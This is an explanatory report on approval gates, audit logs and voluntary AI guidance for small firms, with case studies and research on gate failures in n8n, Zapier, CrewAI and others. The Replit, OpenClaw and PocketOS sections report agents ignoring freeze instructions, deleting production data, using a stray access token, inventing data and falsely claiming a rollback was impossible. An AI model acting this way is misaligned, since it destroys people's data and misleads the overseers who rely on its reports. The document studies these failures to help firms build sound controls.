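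As with DSIT's UK survey, a firm can report checking without having an approval gate. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* gives the relevant survey option as "We/We will check AI results before they affect customers/clients," so an owner who only intends to start checking could tick it. None of the options covers keeping a log of what an AI system did, so the Pulse can't show how many small firms have one. Saadeldin adds that agentic AI remains "largely untapped" among these firms, which suggests that few of them had an agent to put behind a gate.

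Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) includes questions about records, but it excludes organisations with fewer than 20 employees. In April and May 2025, the company surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI at organisations using or introducing it. A third said their organisation had the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in place. Respondents also rated their organisation's performance and, separately, reported which practices it had implemented.

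| Subject | Highly confident | Practices implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | 58% | 37% have ways for a person to intervene in AI decisions; 23% have specific controls for autonomous or self-learning systems |
| Records | 52% | 49% document how they developed their AI; 32% keep structured records of its use |

Fifth Quadrant reports a 35-point gap on human control by comparing 58% with 23%. The 37% figure matches the confidence question more closely and would make the gap 21 points. For records, Fifth Quadrant compares 52% with the 49% who document development, a gap of 3 points. Records of use are closer to an audit log, and comparing 52% with the 32% who keep them gives a gap of 20 points.

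Neither survey included inspections of approval gates or audit logs. The index compares respondents' general confidence with their answers about specific practices, so it can reveal overconfidence but can't verify that any practice exists. The same caution applies to a well-known result from the year before. Ed Husic's statement as industry minister, *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, cited the 2024 index as showing that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, and that only 29% were right.

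### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's guidance is also voluntary, but it deals with agents more directly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, particularly an irreversible one such as a payment or a permanent deletion. It also warns about automation bias and recommends auditing whether human oversight is still working. A small firm could do this cheaply by occasionally putting a wrong refund in the approval queue and checking whether the reviewer stops it. *Foundations* recommends training for overseers, but not such a test.

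The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and 17% of the organisations in Fifth Quadrant's index said they used it. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. It also consulted on how to identify agents, control their permissions and trace their actions. This work is mostly for companies that build or run agents at scale. The Ballarat plumber is more likely to benefit through better permissions and logs in a product than by reading a NIST document.

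### Is advice enough?

*Foundations* and its templates are free, and a firm can start with the 13 basic steps and skip controls that don't suit its work. To show why firms need this flexibility, the National AI Centre gives the example of a chatbot that answers simple questions while staff are there to monitor it. The risk is low, but it grows if the same chatbot runs all night and takes on harder questions. A single legal requirement for both uses would probably be too strict for the first or too loose for the second. Following the voluntary advice still takes time, and so does each approval, as a later calculation for a twelve-person firm shows.

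There is some evidence that organisations find such guidance useful. In the index, 52% of those with AI standards or guidelines said these had made them more efficient and reduced risk. However, this figure is self-reported and covers internal rules as well as the government's.

The first argument against relying on advice is that few businesses take it up. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that nearly 250 organisations completed an online self-assessment based on the index, and calls this a strong signal of how seriously businesses take responsible AI. But Australia has 2.7 million small businesses, according to their national council, quoted in Dynamic Business' *Why most small businesses using AI still aren’t seeing productivity gains*. Even if only 11% of them use AI, 250 is fewer than one in 1,000 of those that do. A New Zealand survey also suggests that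 more businesses use AI than govern its use. *AI Adoption Surges Among SMEs, but Businesses Risk Falling Behind* (2026), by the employers' association EMA, reports that 83% of surveyed member businesses used AI and 13% had an AI policy, which is one of the first steps in *Foundations*.

A more serious weakness is that firms have less reason to adopt a safeguard when the harm falls on someone else. The most common safeguard in the Pulse is checking an AI's output, which protects the firm's own money and reputation. Complaints processes, which mainly protect customers, are much less common. Voluntary guidance therefore seems better suited to supplier payments, where the firm loses its own money if it skips the check, than to a system that might wrongly turn away a customer.

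No one yet knows whether a binding rule would work better for small firms. The EU's duties for deployers of high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, and they won't cover most refund or booking workflows. The Australian Bureau of Statistics plans to add questions about how businesses use AI to its 2026–27 survey. If the survey covered whether firms keep records of what their AI systems do, it would produce Australia's first official figure on this practice.

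## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a database of business contacts at SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to stop making changes. He got the data back, so the lasting damage was small.

Most of the evidence comes from posts and screenshots that Lemkin published at the time, and from replies by Amjad Masad, the chief executive of Replit, which supplied the agent. The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also doubts that a quickly built trial project was a production system, one that real customers depend on.

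### The freeze, the deletion and the rollback

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language, which is called vibe coding. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's early posts, which were enthusiastic. After three and a half days, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he didn't mind. Then he noticed that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and reports.

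Lemkin imposed a code freeze, an instruction not to change the software. One of his directives was to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the whole database anyway. According to SaaStr's own account, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

That account also mentions eleven warnings in capital letters, all about the freeze. But some may have been about fake data, because The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about the warnings right after his complaint that the agent had created 4,000 fictional people.

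When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" at empty query results and run commands without permission. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, though several news reports treated it as a confession, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. Masad confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the production database.

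The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, couldn't restore the database because every version was gone. Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, credits Replit. Both accounts could fairly describe a customer using Replit's own rollback feature. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such an answer next time.

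### Replit's changes

On 20 July, Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit had begun to give each project separate development and production databases, and it was working on a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. Masad said the agent had given the wrong answer about recovery because it lacked access to the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

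On the same day, Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in tools like Replit. Seconds later, by his account, the agent broke another freeze. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. The mode is now available and, according to Real Python, drafts a task list before the agent touches code or data. It protects users who switch it on, but does not quite amount to a lock on the project.

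The database protection is firmer. According to Replit's documentation, the agent currently can't modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. The agent can restructure the development database, but those changes reach production only when the user publishes the app and approves them. Before that approval, the software flags changes that could remove data and lets the user try the app on a temporary copy. In October 2025, Replit also began keeping deleted databases for seven days (Palmer, 2025).

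### Instructions and enforced gates

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction typed into the chat, and it left the agent's write access to the live database unchanged. It therefore couldn't block the deletion, although it does show that the agent hadn't misunderstood what Lemkin wanted.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta whose job is to make AI systems behave as people intend, had a similar experience in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

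Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session grows too long, the software around the model replaces older material with a shorter version, which can leave out a rule. The test inbox may have been too small to trigger this. If so, the agent's weeks of good behaviour there were little evidence of how it would behave in the main inbox.

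An enforced approval gate doesn't depend on the model's memory, because the software holds a delete request even if the model has lost the rule or never received it. Yan (2026) draws the same distinction from Yue's case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* and adds that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late.

A firm can test whether its approval gate is enforced or is only an instruction to the agent by creating a dummy record and telling the agent to delete it without asking for approval. If the agent succeeds, the gate is only an instruction.

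OpenClaw can enforce approvals for commands on the host computer, but a user may have to turn them on. According to its documentation as of May 2026, a single trusted user's agent runs these commands without asking by default, though this doesn't establish what Yue's settings were in February. The documentation's page on prompt injection, the hiding of hostile instructions in text that an agent reads, classes approvals and tool restrictions as "hard enforcement" and recommends them wherever the user couldn't accept the possible damage.

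### Controls that could have helped SaaStr

An approval gate on destructive database commands could have prevented the deletion if Lemkin had understood what he was approving, but he might not have. SaaStr acknowledged that its team never imagined the preview and live versions of the app shared a single database. Someone who assumed they were separate might have approved a request to clear "the database" as routine tidying of test data. Lemkin had also spent more than 100 hours on the project, so a gate on every command would have risked approval fatigue. A useful gate would have applied only to deletions and structural changes, and would have shown that the records were live and how many there were. Even such a gate can fail after the software has recorded the person's decision, as can happen with the workflow tool n8n.

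Separate test and live databases would have prevented the loss even if no one had reviewed the agent's actions. The agent would have emptied a test copy, and Lemkin would have lost some time. SaaStr reaches the same conclusion. Data can still be lost when changes move from one database to the other. Replit warns, for example, that if a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, the data in it is dropped. Replit's protection covers the production database that Replit manages, so a firm that connects its app to an outside database would need to check what the agent can do there.

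**Restricted credentials** could also have prevented the deletion, since a database login can allow a program to read and add records but not delete them. But building an app often involves creating and removing tables, so on a shared database this restriction would have blocked much of the work Lemkin wanted done. It becomes practical once development and production have separate databases, because the agent can have full control of the first and read-only access to the second. Guarded commits, a design that ties each approval to one action, also use separate credentials.

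A backup couldn't have stopped the deletion, but it shortened the loss to about a day. It might not have done even that if Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer and started rebuilding the list by hand. A firm that had practised a restore and written down the steps wouldn't have needed to ask the agent. Rollback also discards everything that happened after the checkpoint, including good work.

An audit log would mainly have explained the loss. It could have recorded the exact command, when it ran and on which database, which would be better evidence than the agent's claim that it panicked. The platform would have to write the log, because the agent had already produced fake reports. An alert attached to the log might have shortened the incident slightly. One of Lemkin's posts suggests that he discovered the deletion when he returned to the project, and an alert could have told him sooner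 that 1,206 records were gone.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records, had a more damaging version of the same accident on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database in nine seconds.

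The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete storage. The deletion erased live data and the backups that Crane could see.

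The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping clients reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

The data turned out to be recoverable. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane's post predates it, so his account of permanently missing reservations is out of date, though the Saturday was still lost.

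PocketOS had two protections that SaaStr lacked: a separate test environment and written rules in the project's configuration against destructive actions. The rules failed, as Lemkin's had. The separation failed because the agent could access a token that worked on the live system. Separate databases would have protected SaaStr only if the agent could not access the live one.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible for the token. Crane complains that every token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the loss, if its limits worked as Abdelwahab describes. But Crane needed a token for live web addresses, and he wanted one that could only change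 addresses.

An approval gate in the coding tool would again have depended on the reviewer. The command contained the word "volumeDelete" and an identification number, but didn't show whether the volume held test data or three months of car reservations. Crane wants hosting providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

Railway chose an undo period. Users who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) extended this to deletions by software. Legitimate scripts therefore don't have to wait for a person. The undo period helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, which PocketOS certainly did, since Crane was writing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

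The undo period doesn't cover every kind of data loss. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science-education business asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received after a database command wiped its live data. Someone replied that PocketOS's case was different because the agent had deleted the underlying storage. SaaStr's records were also deleted by database commands. A small firm therefore needs to ask its provider about both kinds of deletion and test a restore of each.

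### What 290 reports show about user approval

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing file access, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues on GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

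They then sorted the reports by cause, and a report could have more than one. Problems with user review contributed in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often by turning on a setting that developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request didn't tell the user enough. At least six reports involved both problems.

The uninformative requests typically showed a command without explaining its effect. One example is a request to run setup.py, a common name for an installation script. Approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. In another, Codex asked permission to run a dense line of code that would replace one word in a file, and offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. The researchers argue that frequent requests and opaque requests make each other worse, because together they push people towards approving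 everything.

The reports also show that problems with instructions like Lemkin's and Yue's occur in other products. The model ignored an instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the instruction had been lost during compaction. A more obedient model might ignore fewer instructions, but it couldn't follow one that compaction had removed from its context.

Enforcement is also incomplete. In 77 reports, an agent could bypass a restriction on one of its tools by running a command instead. A gate on the "delete file" tool does little if the agent can delete the same file another way.

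Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% involved damage that was easy to repair.

Nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from, so these figures can't be converted into rates. Eighty bad outcomes would be 0.08% of 100,000 sessions with automatic approval, but 0.0008% of ten million. The comparison between 80 and 31 also doesn't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than a bad approval screen, because far more people may use it.

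The 40% probably overstates how often damage is permanent, because people are more likely to write about losing a dissertation than about restoring a file in a minute. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Cursor for 37, but the difference could be due to how many users each product has, or where they post complaints, as easily as to how safe each product is.

The missing successes matter most for judging approval gates. When a reviewer spots a mistake in a request and rejects it, there is usually no damage and nothing to post about. A collection of failures can show designers that people approve harmful actions when requests are frequent or unclear, and how that happens, but not what share of harmful requests reviewers catch.

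Zhong and colleagues propose having the user review an agent's changes after it finishes working. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds the changes in a separate area, then shows the user which files the agent changed or deleted, and the user decides whether to keep the result. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed fewer answers from the user. The tests didn't measure whether a tired person would read the final list. The method also covers only files, so payments and emails would still need a gate.

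## n8n: how an approval step is built and how it can fail

n8n is a workflow automation tool that firms can run on their own server. Users build a workflow by placing steps on a screen and drawing lines between them. An agent is a single step in the workflow, called AI Agent, with its tools attached to it.

n8n offers two kinds of approval gate. Reviewers may not notice the difference, because both kinds send them a message with two buttons. If the gate is on an agent's tool, n8n itself cancels a rejected call. If the gate is between two ordinary steps, n8n only passes on the reviewer's answer, and whoever built the workflow must add a step that reads it.

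### A gate on an agent's tool

Suppose the lamp shop's owner builds an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* explains how to require approval for the refunds. The owner opens the agent's list of tools, adds a human review step, chooses one of nine channels for the approval requests (such as Slack, Gmail, WhatsApp or Microsoft Teams) and connects the refund tool to that step. The order look-up tool stays connected directly to the agent and runs without approval.

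When a customer complains about a cracked shade, the run then goes like this:

1. The agent decides to call the refund tool and fills in the order number and the amount.
2. n8n pauses the run before the tool starts.
3. n8n sends the owner a message about the proposed call.
4. The owner approves or denies it.
5. If the owner approves, n8n runs the tool with the values the agent chose. If the owner denies it, n8n cancels the call and informs the agent.

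The builder can write the message in step 3, using one placeholder for the tool's name and another for the values the agent wants to use, and the reviewer needs both. In an example from n8n's *Production AI Playbook*, an agent sends contracts to customers, and the reviewer sees "The agent wants to call Send_Contract" above the two buttons. n8n warns in the same example that one wrong email address could send a binding document to the wrong person, but the sentence the reviewer sees doesn't include the address. The tool's name is whatever label the builder gave it, so if a refund tool were labelled "HTTP Request 2", the owner would learn almost nothing from the name.

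After a denial, the agent carries on with the conversation. n8n tells builders to state in the agent's standing instructions which tools need approval and whether the agent should respond to a denial by telling the customer, suggesting an alternative or asking for clarification. The denied action stays blocked even without these instructions, but they may affect what the agent does next. If the discount tool has no gate, the agent might offer an £84 discount code instead to settle the complaint. The owner therefore needs to gate every tool that can give money away.

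n8n describes only two outcomes for this kind of gate, approve and deny. The owner should find out by experiment what happens when nobody answers.

### A gate between two steps

In a fixed workflow, the builder adds an approval step with an operation called "send and wait for response". The workflow might draft a reply to a customer, send the draft to Slack with two buttons and pause. When someone presses a button, the run resumes and passes the answer to the next step as data. n8n tells builders to add a step after the pause to check the answer. If the reviewer approved, the workflow sends the email; otherwise, the draft goes to a person or back to the model for revision.

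The builder can also limit the wait. n8n suggests two to four hours for routine approvals and 24 hours for strategic ones. When the time runs out, the workflow continues "with no approval data attached", and what happens next depends on how the builder worded the next check. If the workflow sends the email only when the reviewer has approved it, nothing goes out, but if it sends the email unless the reviewer has rejected it, the email goes out without approval.

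n8n recommends three routes to avoid this. The workflow first checks whether there is any answer at all and escalates if there isn't, then separates approvals from rejections. For customer-facing work, it suggests escalating to a manager. In a five-person shop the manager may be the person who missed the first message, so doing nothing is often the better default.

Anyone who has the link can answer a standard n8n approval request in Slack. According to n8n's *Approvals*, the link is signed so that nobody can alter it, but n8n can't identify who clicked it. n8n records the answer and the time. An audit log built from that output would lack the reviewer's name, although n8n's playbook advises firms to log the reviewer's identity with every decision.

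A newer option lets the builder list the permitted approvers and records the name, username and email address of whoever responds. If the list is empty, anyone who can see the message can respond, which in a shared channel means every member. As of late 2026 the feature is a preview, and n8n advises against relying on it for live workflows. A firm that can't use it yet could send each request as a direct message to one person, who is then probably the one who clicked, though this doesn't prove it.

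### The same gate in Zapier, Make and Power Automate

Three competing tools also have approval steps, but they leave different decisions to the builder.

Zapier has a step called Request Approval. The builder chooses whether a rejection stops the run or lets it continue, and makes a similar choice for an expired request. Letting the run continue can be useful, for instance to tell a customer that the shop has refused a refund. But if a later step issues the refund and no step checks the decision first, the refund goes through despite the rejection. Reviewers must log in to Zapier, and they can correct the content before approving it if the builder allows this. On a Pro account, users can send requests only to themselves, so a shop that wants a second person to approve payments needs a Team or Enterprise account.

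Zapier also describes a weaker control for its AI agents. *Add approval steps to your agent's instructions* suggests adding a sentence that tells the agent to ask for confirmation before continuing. This is only an instruction, like the code freeze at SaaStr. Alternatively, a fixed workflow can have a Request Approval step after the agent's step. That can hold whatever comes next, but it can't stop an email the agent has already sent.

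Make's approval feature is out of reach for most small firms because it is in closed beta and limited to invited customers on the Enterprise plan, according to Make's *Human in the Loop*. One module creates a review link, and another starts when a reviewer finishes, according to Make's *Connect Human in the loop (Enterprise) integrations*. The second module starts whether the reviewer approved, adjusted or cancelled the request, so the builder has to check which of these happened.

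In Power Automate, the builder names the approvers and fills in an "If yes" and an "If no" branch, as Microsoft's *Create and test an approval workflow with Power Automate* shows with a holiday request. A run can last at most 30 days, and Jones (2026) notes that this includes time spent waiting for approval. Microsoft suggests splitting slower approvals into two workflows, one to send the request and one to act on the answer. Microsoft's *Human in the loop*, which covers the approval connector for its agent-building product Copilot Studio, states that the responses "Approve" and "Reject" are case-sensitive. A check for "reject" might therefore never match.

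| Tool | Who can answer | After a rejection | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n, agent's tool | Depends on the channel | n8n cancels the call and informs the agent | Two outcomes described, neither for silence |
| n8n, between steps | In Slack, anyone with the link, or listed approvers in the preview | The run continues, and a later step must check the answer | The run continues without an answer after the time limit |
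| Zapier | Reviewers with a Zapier login | The run stops or continues, as the builder chose | The run ends or continues, as the builder chose |
| Make | Whoever has the review link | A separate trigger fires with the status "canceled" | No time limit among the listed settings |
| Power Automate | Approvers named by the builder, including guests | The run takes the "If no" branch | The run times out after 30 days |

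### How many public workflows have a gate

n8n users publish workflows for others to copy, which gives researchers a rare view of what people build. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. They traced the lines from each model to any step that acts on an outside service, such as sending an email or changing a database, and checked what lay between.

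Only 167 workflows, or 2.8%, had a person between the model's output and an outside service. In 1,592, or 26.5%, the output could reach an outside service with no control that the researchers could detect. Another 2,509 had some automatic logic in between, such as a check on the output's format. In 1,363, the output didn't reach an outside service at all, and the researchers couldn't trace the remaining 372.

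These figures don't mean that a quarter of the workflows are dangerous. Posting a summary to the firm's own Slack channel counts as an external action, and few firms would want to require approval for that. Many public workflows are also tutorials or demonstrations, and a firm that copies one may add a gate before using it.

The count of gated workflows could be too high or too low. Tang and colleagues classified a workflow as human-gated if any route had a gate, even if another route had none. They also treated the lines that attach tools to an agent separately from the lines that set the order of steps. An agent that sends email through an attached tool may therefore not have counted as acting on an outside service, and a gate on that tool might not have been counted either.

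One workflow in the study is close to what a small firm might want. Someone uploads an invoice to Slack, a language model extracts the details, and ordinary code tidies them, looks for duplicates and compares them with existing records. If the case is ambiguous, a person chooses in Slack whether to record the invoice as paid, record it as unpaid or archive it. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to check most invoices. But Tang and colleagues point out that the automatic checks mainly catch output that is malformed, duplicated or inconsistent. If the model extracts £1,300 as £1,800 in a valid format, the invoice may never reach a person.

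n8n's blog has examples from small businesses, although a vendor chose them and the businesses supplied the results. Inland Powerwash, a cleaning company, has a workflow that drafts prices and sends them to a technician on Telegram, who can adjust or approve them before the customer sees them. Windoorfull Imports, which sells windows, requires a person to review quotes above $5,000. By logging the reason for every correction, its staff found a recurring problem with dimensions and added an automatic check that now flags 70% of those cases before review. In this case the log made the gate cheaper to run.

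n8n recommends beginning with more approvals than seem necessary and removing them as evidence builds up. It treats a 99% approval rate as a strong sign that a step can run by itself with occasional checks. That advice is risky for payments. A reviewer who has stopped reading also approves 99% of requests, and the approval rate can't distinguish that reviewer from an accurate agent. The shop would need to check some of the approved refunds against the customers' emails before dropping the gate.

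### Rejected actions that went ahead

A workflow can include an approval gate that has no effect. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, looked for such gates by running public n8n workflows instead of just inspecting their structure. They kept each workflow's original steps from the approval onwards and intercepted its calls to outside services, so no real email or post went out. They ran each workflow twice with the same content, answering Approve once and Reject once.

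The researchers drew on a collection of 5,606 public workflows, of which 267 had a built-in waiting step. They selected 100 workflows whose approval paths they could interpret. They excluded 33 because the paired runs didn't finish, two because the action didn't happen even after Approve, and six because the two outcomes weren't comparable. Of the remaining 59, 55 blocked the action after Reject and four carried it out.

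Three of the four workflows, numbered 5152, 5312 and 8318, never checked the answer. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. Pressing either button had the same effect, because n8n resumes the run after any answer and the builder hadn't made the next step depend on the answer. A builder who tested only the Approve button would have seen the workflow pause, resume and work as intended.

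Workflow 11526 did check the reviewer's answer and took the correct branch after Reject, but on that branch it wrote "Approved" in the status field. This looks like a copying mistake, and Deng and colleagues fixed it by changing that one word to "Pending". The mistake could cause harm if another workflow paid every invoice marked "Approved". An audit log that copied the field would then wrongly show that the reviewer had agreed to the payment.

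All four workflows would pass a check that looked only for a gate. Tang and colleagues used that kind of check, so their 2.8% figure includes gates whether or not they work.

Four out of 59 is 6.8%, but the researchers state that their samples do not estimate how common these faults are in actual use. They chose workflows with paths they could interpret, and messier workflows might fail more or less often. The result does show that ordinary builders make both mistakes and publish the faulty workflows for others to copy.

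### Approved actions that never happened

A gate can also fail by losing work that the reviewer approved. This harm is easier to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. The owner presses Approve and considers the matter closed, but the software never issues the refund and the customer keeps waiting for it.

Deng and colleagues found this fault in CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents. It arose when a workflow had split into parallel branches, or was choosing between routes, and one part had to wait for approval. CrewAI saved the approval and the business data correctly, but when the run resumed, the approved step was missing from its list of pending steps. CrewAI skipped 336 of 672 approved actions, while all 672 rejected actions stayed blocked. After the researchers repaired the code that resumes a paused run, all 672 approved actions went through.

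The tests repeated 42 proposed actions under conditions that the researchers chose, and only some of those conditions triggered the fault. The 50% is therefore not a failure rate for CrewAI's users.

Google's Agent Development Kit had a narrower problem. The researchers gave it three tasks, each with two cancellations for a person to approve. When both approvals arrived in one reply, the software carried out only one cancellation. This happened in all three tasks with each of the three language models they tried. The software carried out both cancellations when the approvals arrived one after the other or in separate replies.

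That result is relevant to n8n's playbook, which recommends gathering many requests into a single digest with buttons for each item. n8n is a different product and may handle this correctly, but a firm that adopts the digest should still test it by approving two items together and checking that both actions happen.

The language model can also fail to carry out an approved action. In a separate test with simulated retail orders, three models completed 293 of 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. In one of the seven failures, the model cancelled one order and then asked again about a second that the person had already approved. In another case, asking again was not a mistake, because the model stopped to tell the person about a price difference that a customer might well want to know about first.

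n8n users can run into similar trouble. A user of version 2.10.4 described one case in a post on the company's forum, *HITL on latest 2.10.4*. A Google Sheets tool worked when connected directly to the agent, but with a gate in another messaging channel, its result apparently didn't get back to the agent after approval. This is a single report about a version older than the one Deng and colleagues tested. If the same thing happened with a refund, the agent might not know that the money had gone out and could propose the refund again.

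A wrong setting can have the same effect. In the preview version of Slack approvals, if the security code is missing from the settings, the buttons still appear, but n8n ignores clicks on them and the workflow keeps waiting.

### Approvals that have gone out of date

The facts can change between the request and the action. Deng and colleagues tested this in a simulated bank using Agno, another toolkit for building agents. A person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then went out before the transfer, so the condition no longer held. Agno still carried out the transfer in all four such cases with each of the three models.

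In a related test, the person approved a transfer, then sent a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. The original transfer went out before the software processed the message, which was only more text for the model to read. Similarly, later clicks on n8n's Slack buttons don't change the first decision.

A long wait makes this problem more likely. The lamp shop's owner might refund a customer by phone at noon, then find the agent's request for the same refund at four and approve it without remembering the call. The builder can add a step after the approval that checks the order again and stops the workflow if the shop has already refunded it. Guarded commits deal with the related risk that the action changes after approval.

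### Approve, reject and expire

A small firm can test its own workflow for the faults found in those four n8n workflows without the researchers' software. It needs to run the workflow three times, approving one request, rejecting one and letting one expire, and check what happened in the real system after each run.

For example, the lamp shop's owner could place three small orders with their own card and request a refund of £1.01 on the first, £1.02 on the second and £1.03 on the third. The different amounts make each refund easy to find in the payment service.

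| Run | What the owner should find | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Approve £1.01 | One refund of £1.01, on the right order | The software lost the approved action, or carried it out twice |
| Reject £1.02 | No refund, no substitute such as a discount code, and no record marked "Approved" | No step checks the answer, another tool lacks a gate, or the rejection branch writes the wrong status |
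| Let £1.03 expire | No refund, and a notice to someone that the request expired | The workflow treats silence as approval, or drops the request without telling anyone |

The owner should check the payment service itself, because a "refund cancelled" message shows only that the workflow reached the step that sends it. A status field can also be wrong, as workflow 11526 shows. For an email, the owner should check the recipient's inbox, and for a deletion, the database.

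Each run should start with a real trigger, such as an email to the support address, because an automation tool's test button may skip the part being tested. Zapier's, for example, creates sample data and doesn't notify the reviewers. For the expiry run, the owner can shorten the time limit to a few minutes and restore it afterwards. Pressing Approve on the expired request will also show whether a late answer can still release the money.

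Two more runs test for less obvious faults. In one, the owner approves two requests at the same moment and checks whether both refunds go through. In the other, the owner refunds an order by hand while the agent's request is waiting, then approves the request and checks whether the customer is refunded twice.

These tests are good at finding mistakes in how the steps are connected, because such mistakes usually appear on every run, but they are poor at finding occasional lapses by the model. In a larger set of retail tests by Deng and colleagues, the models left 68 of 3,300 approved tasks unfinished, or about 2%. At that rate, a single approved run would reveal the problem about one time in 50, and 30 runs would miss it more often than not. Comparing approved refunds with the payment service's records each month is a better way to find these lapses.

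The owner should repeat the three runs after changing the workflow, switching to another language model or updating n8n. An owner who copies a workflow from a public collection should do the runs before using it with real customers, even if its diagram has a box labelled "Approval".

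## Guarded commits: a design that ties each approval to one action

Even an approval gate that reliably blocks rejected actions, unlike the faulty n8n workflows, can release something the reviewer never saw. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to how most systems record approvals. A log line that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version of the content she approved, which of the firm's rules applied or which route the workflow took. If the content changes after she approves it, the software has no record of the approved version to compare it with.

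The agent may also be able to act without Alice's approval. Before agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub typically held the login used to release it. Now the agent's own process may hold that credential (the key or password that lets a program act on an account) while Alice reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can release the change whatever she decides.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories in which real agent products took actions that their approvals didn't cover. All 17 problems have since been fixed.

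### A ledger, a snapshot and a separate key-holder

A guarded commit makes approval a condition that software checks immediately before an irreversible action. The software writes each decision to an append-only ledger, where no one can change or delete existing entries. Each entry includes a snapshot of the evidence the reviewer saw, the reviewer's identity, the time and the version of the firm's approval rules.

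A separate program, the adapter, holds the only credential for the action. The agent can send the adapter a payment request but cannot make the payment itself. The adapter looks up the approval in the ledger and makes the payment only if the approval matches the request.

To compare the two, the adapter uses a content hash, a short string of characters calculated from the content. The same content always gives the same string, while changing even one digit gives a different one. Finding other content with the same hash is practically impossible. The software can store the hash at approval, recalculate it just before the action and see whether anything has changed. It first has to put the content in a standard form, because "£1,240" and "£1240.00" would otherwise have different hashes.

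### The four conditions

Suppose the lamp shop lets its bookkeeper approve supplier payments up to £500 and requires the owner's approval for anything larger. Before each payment, the adapter would check four conditions.

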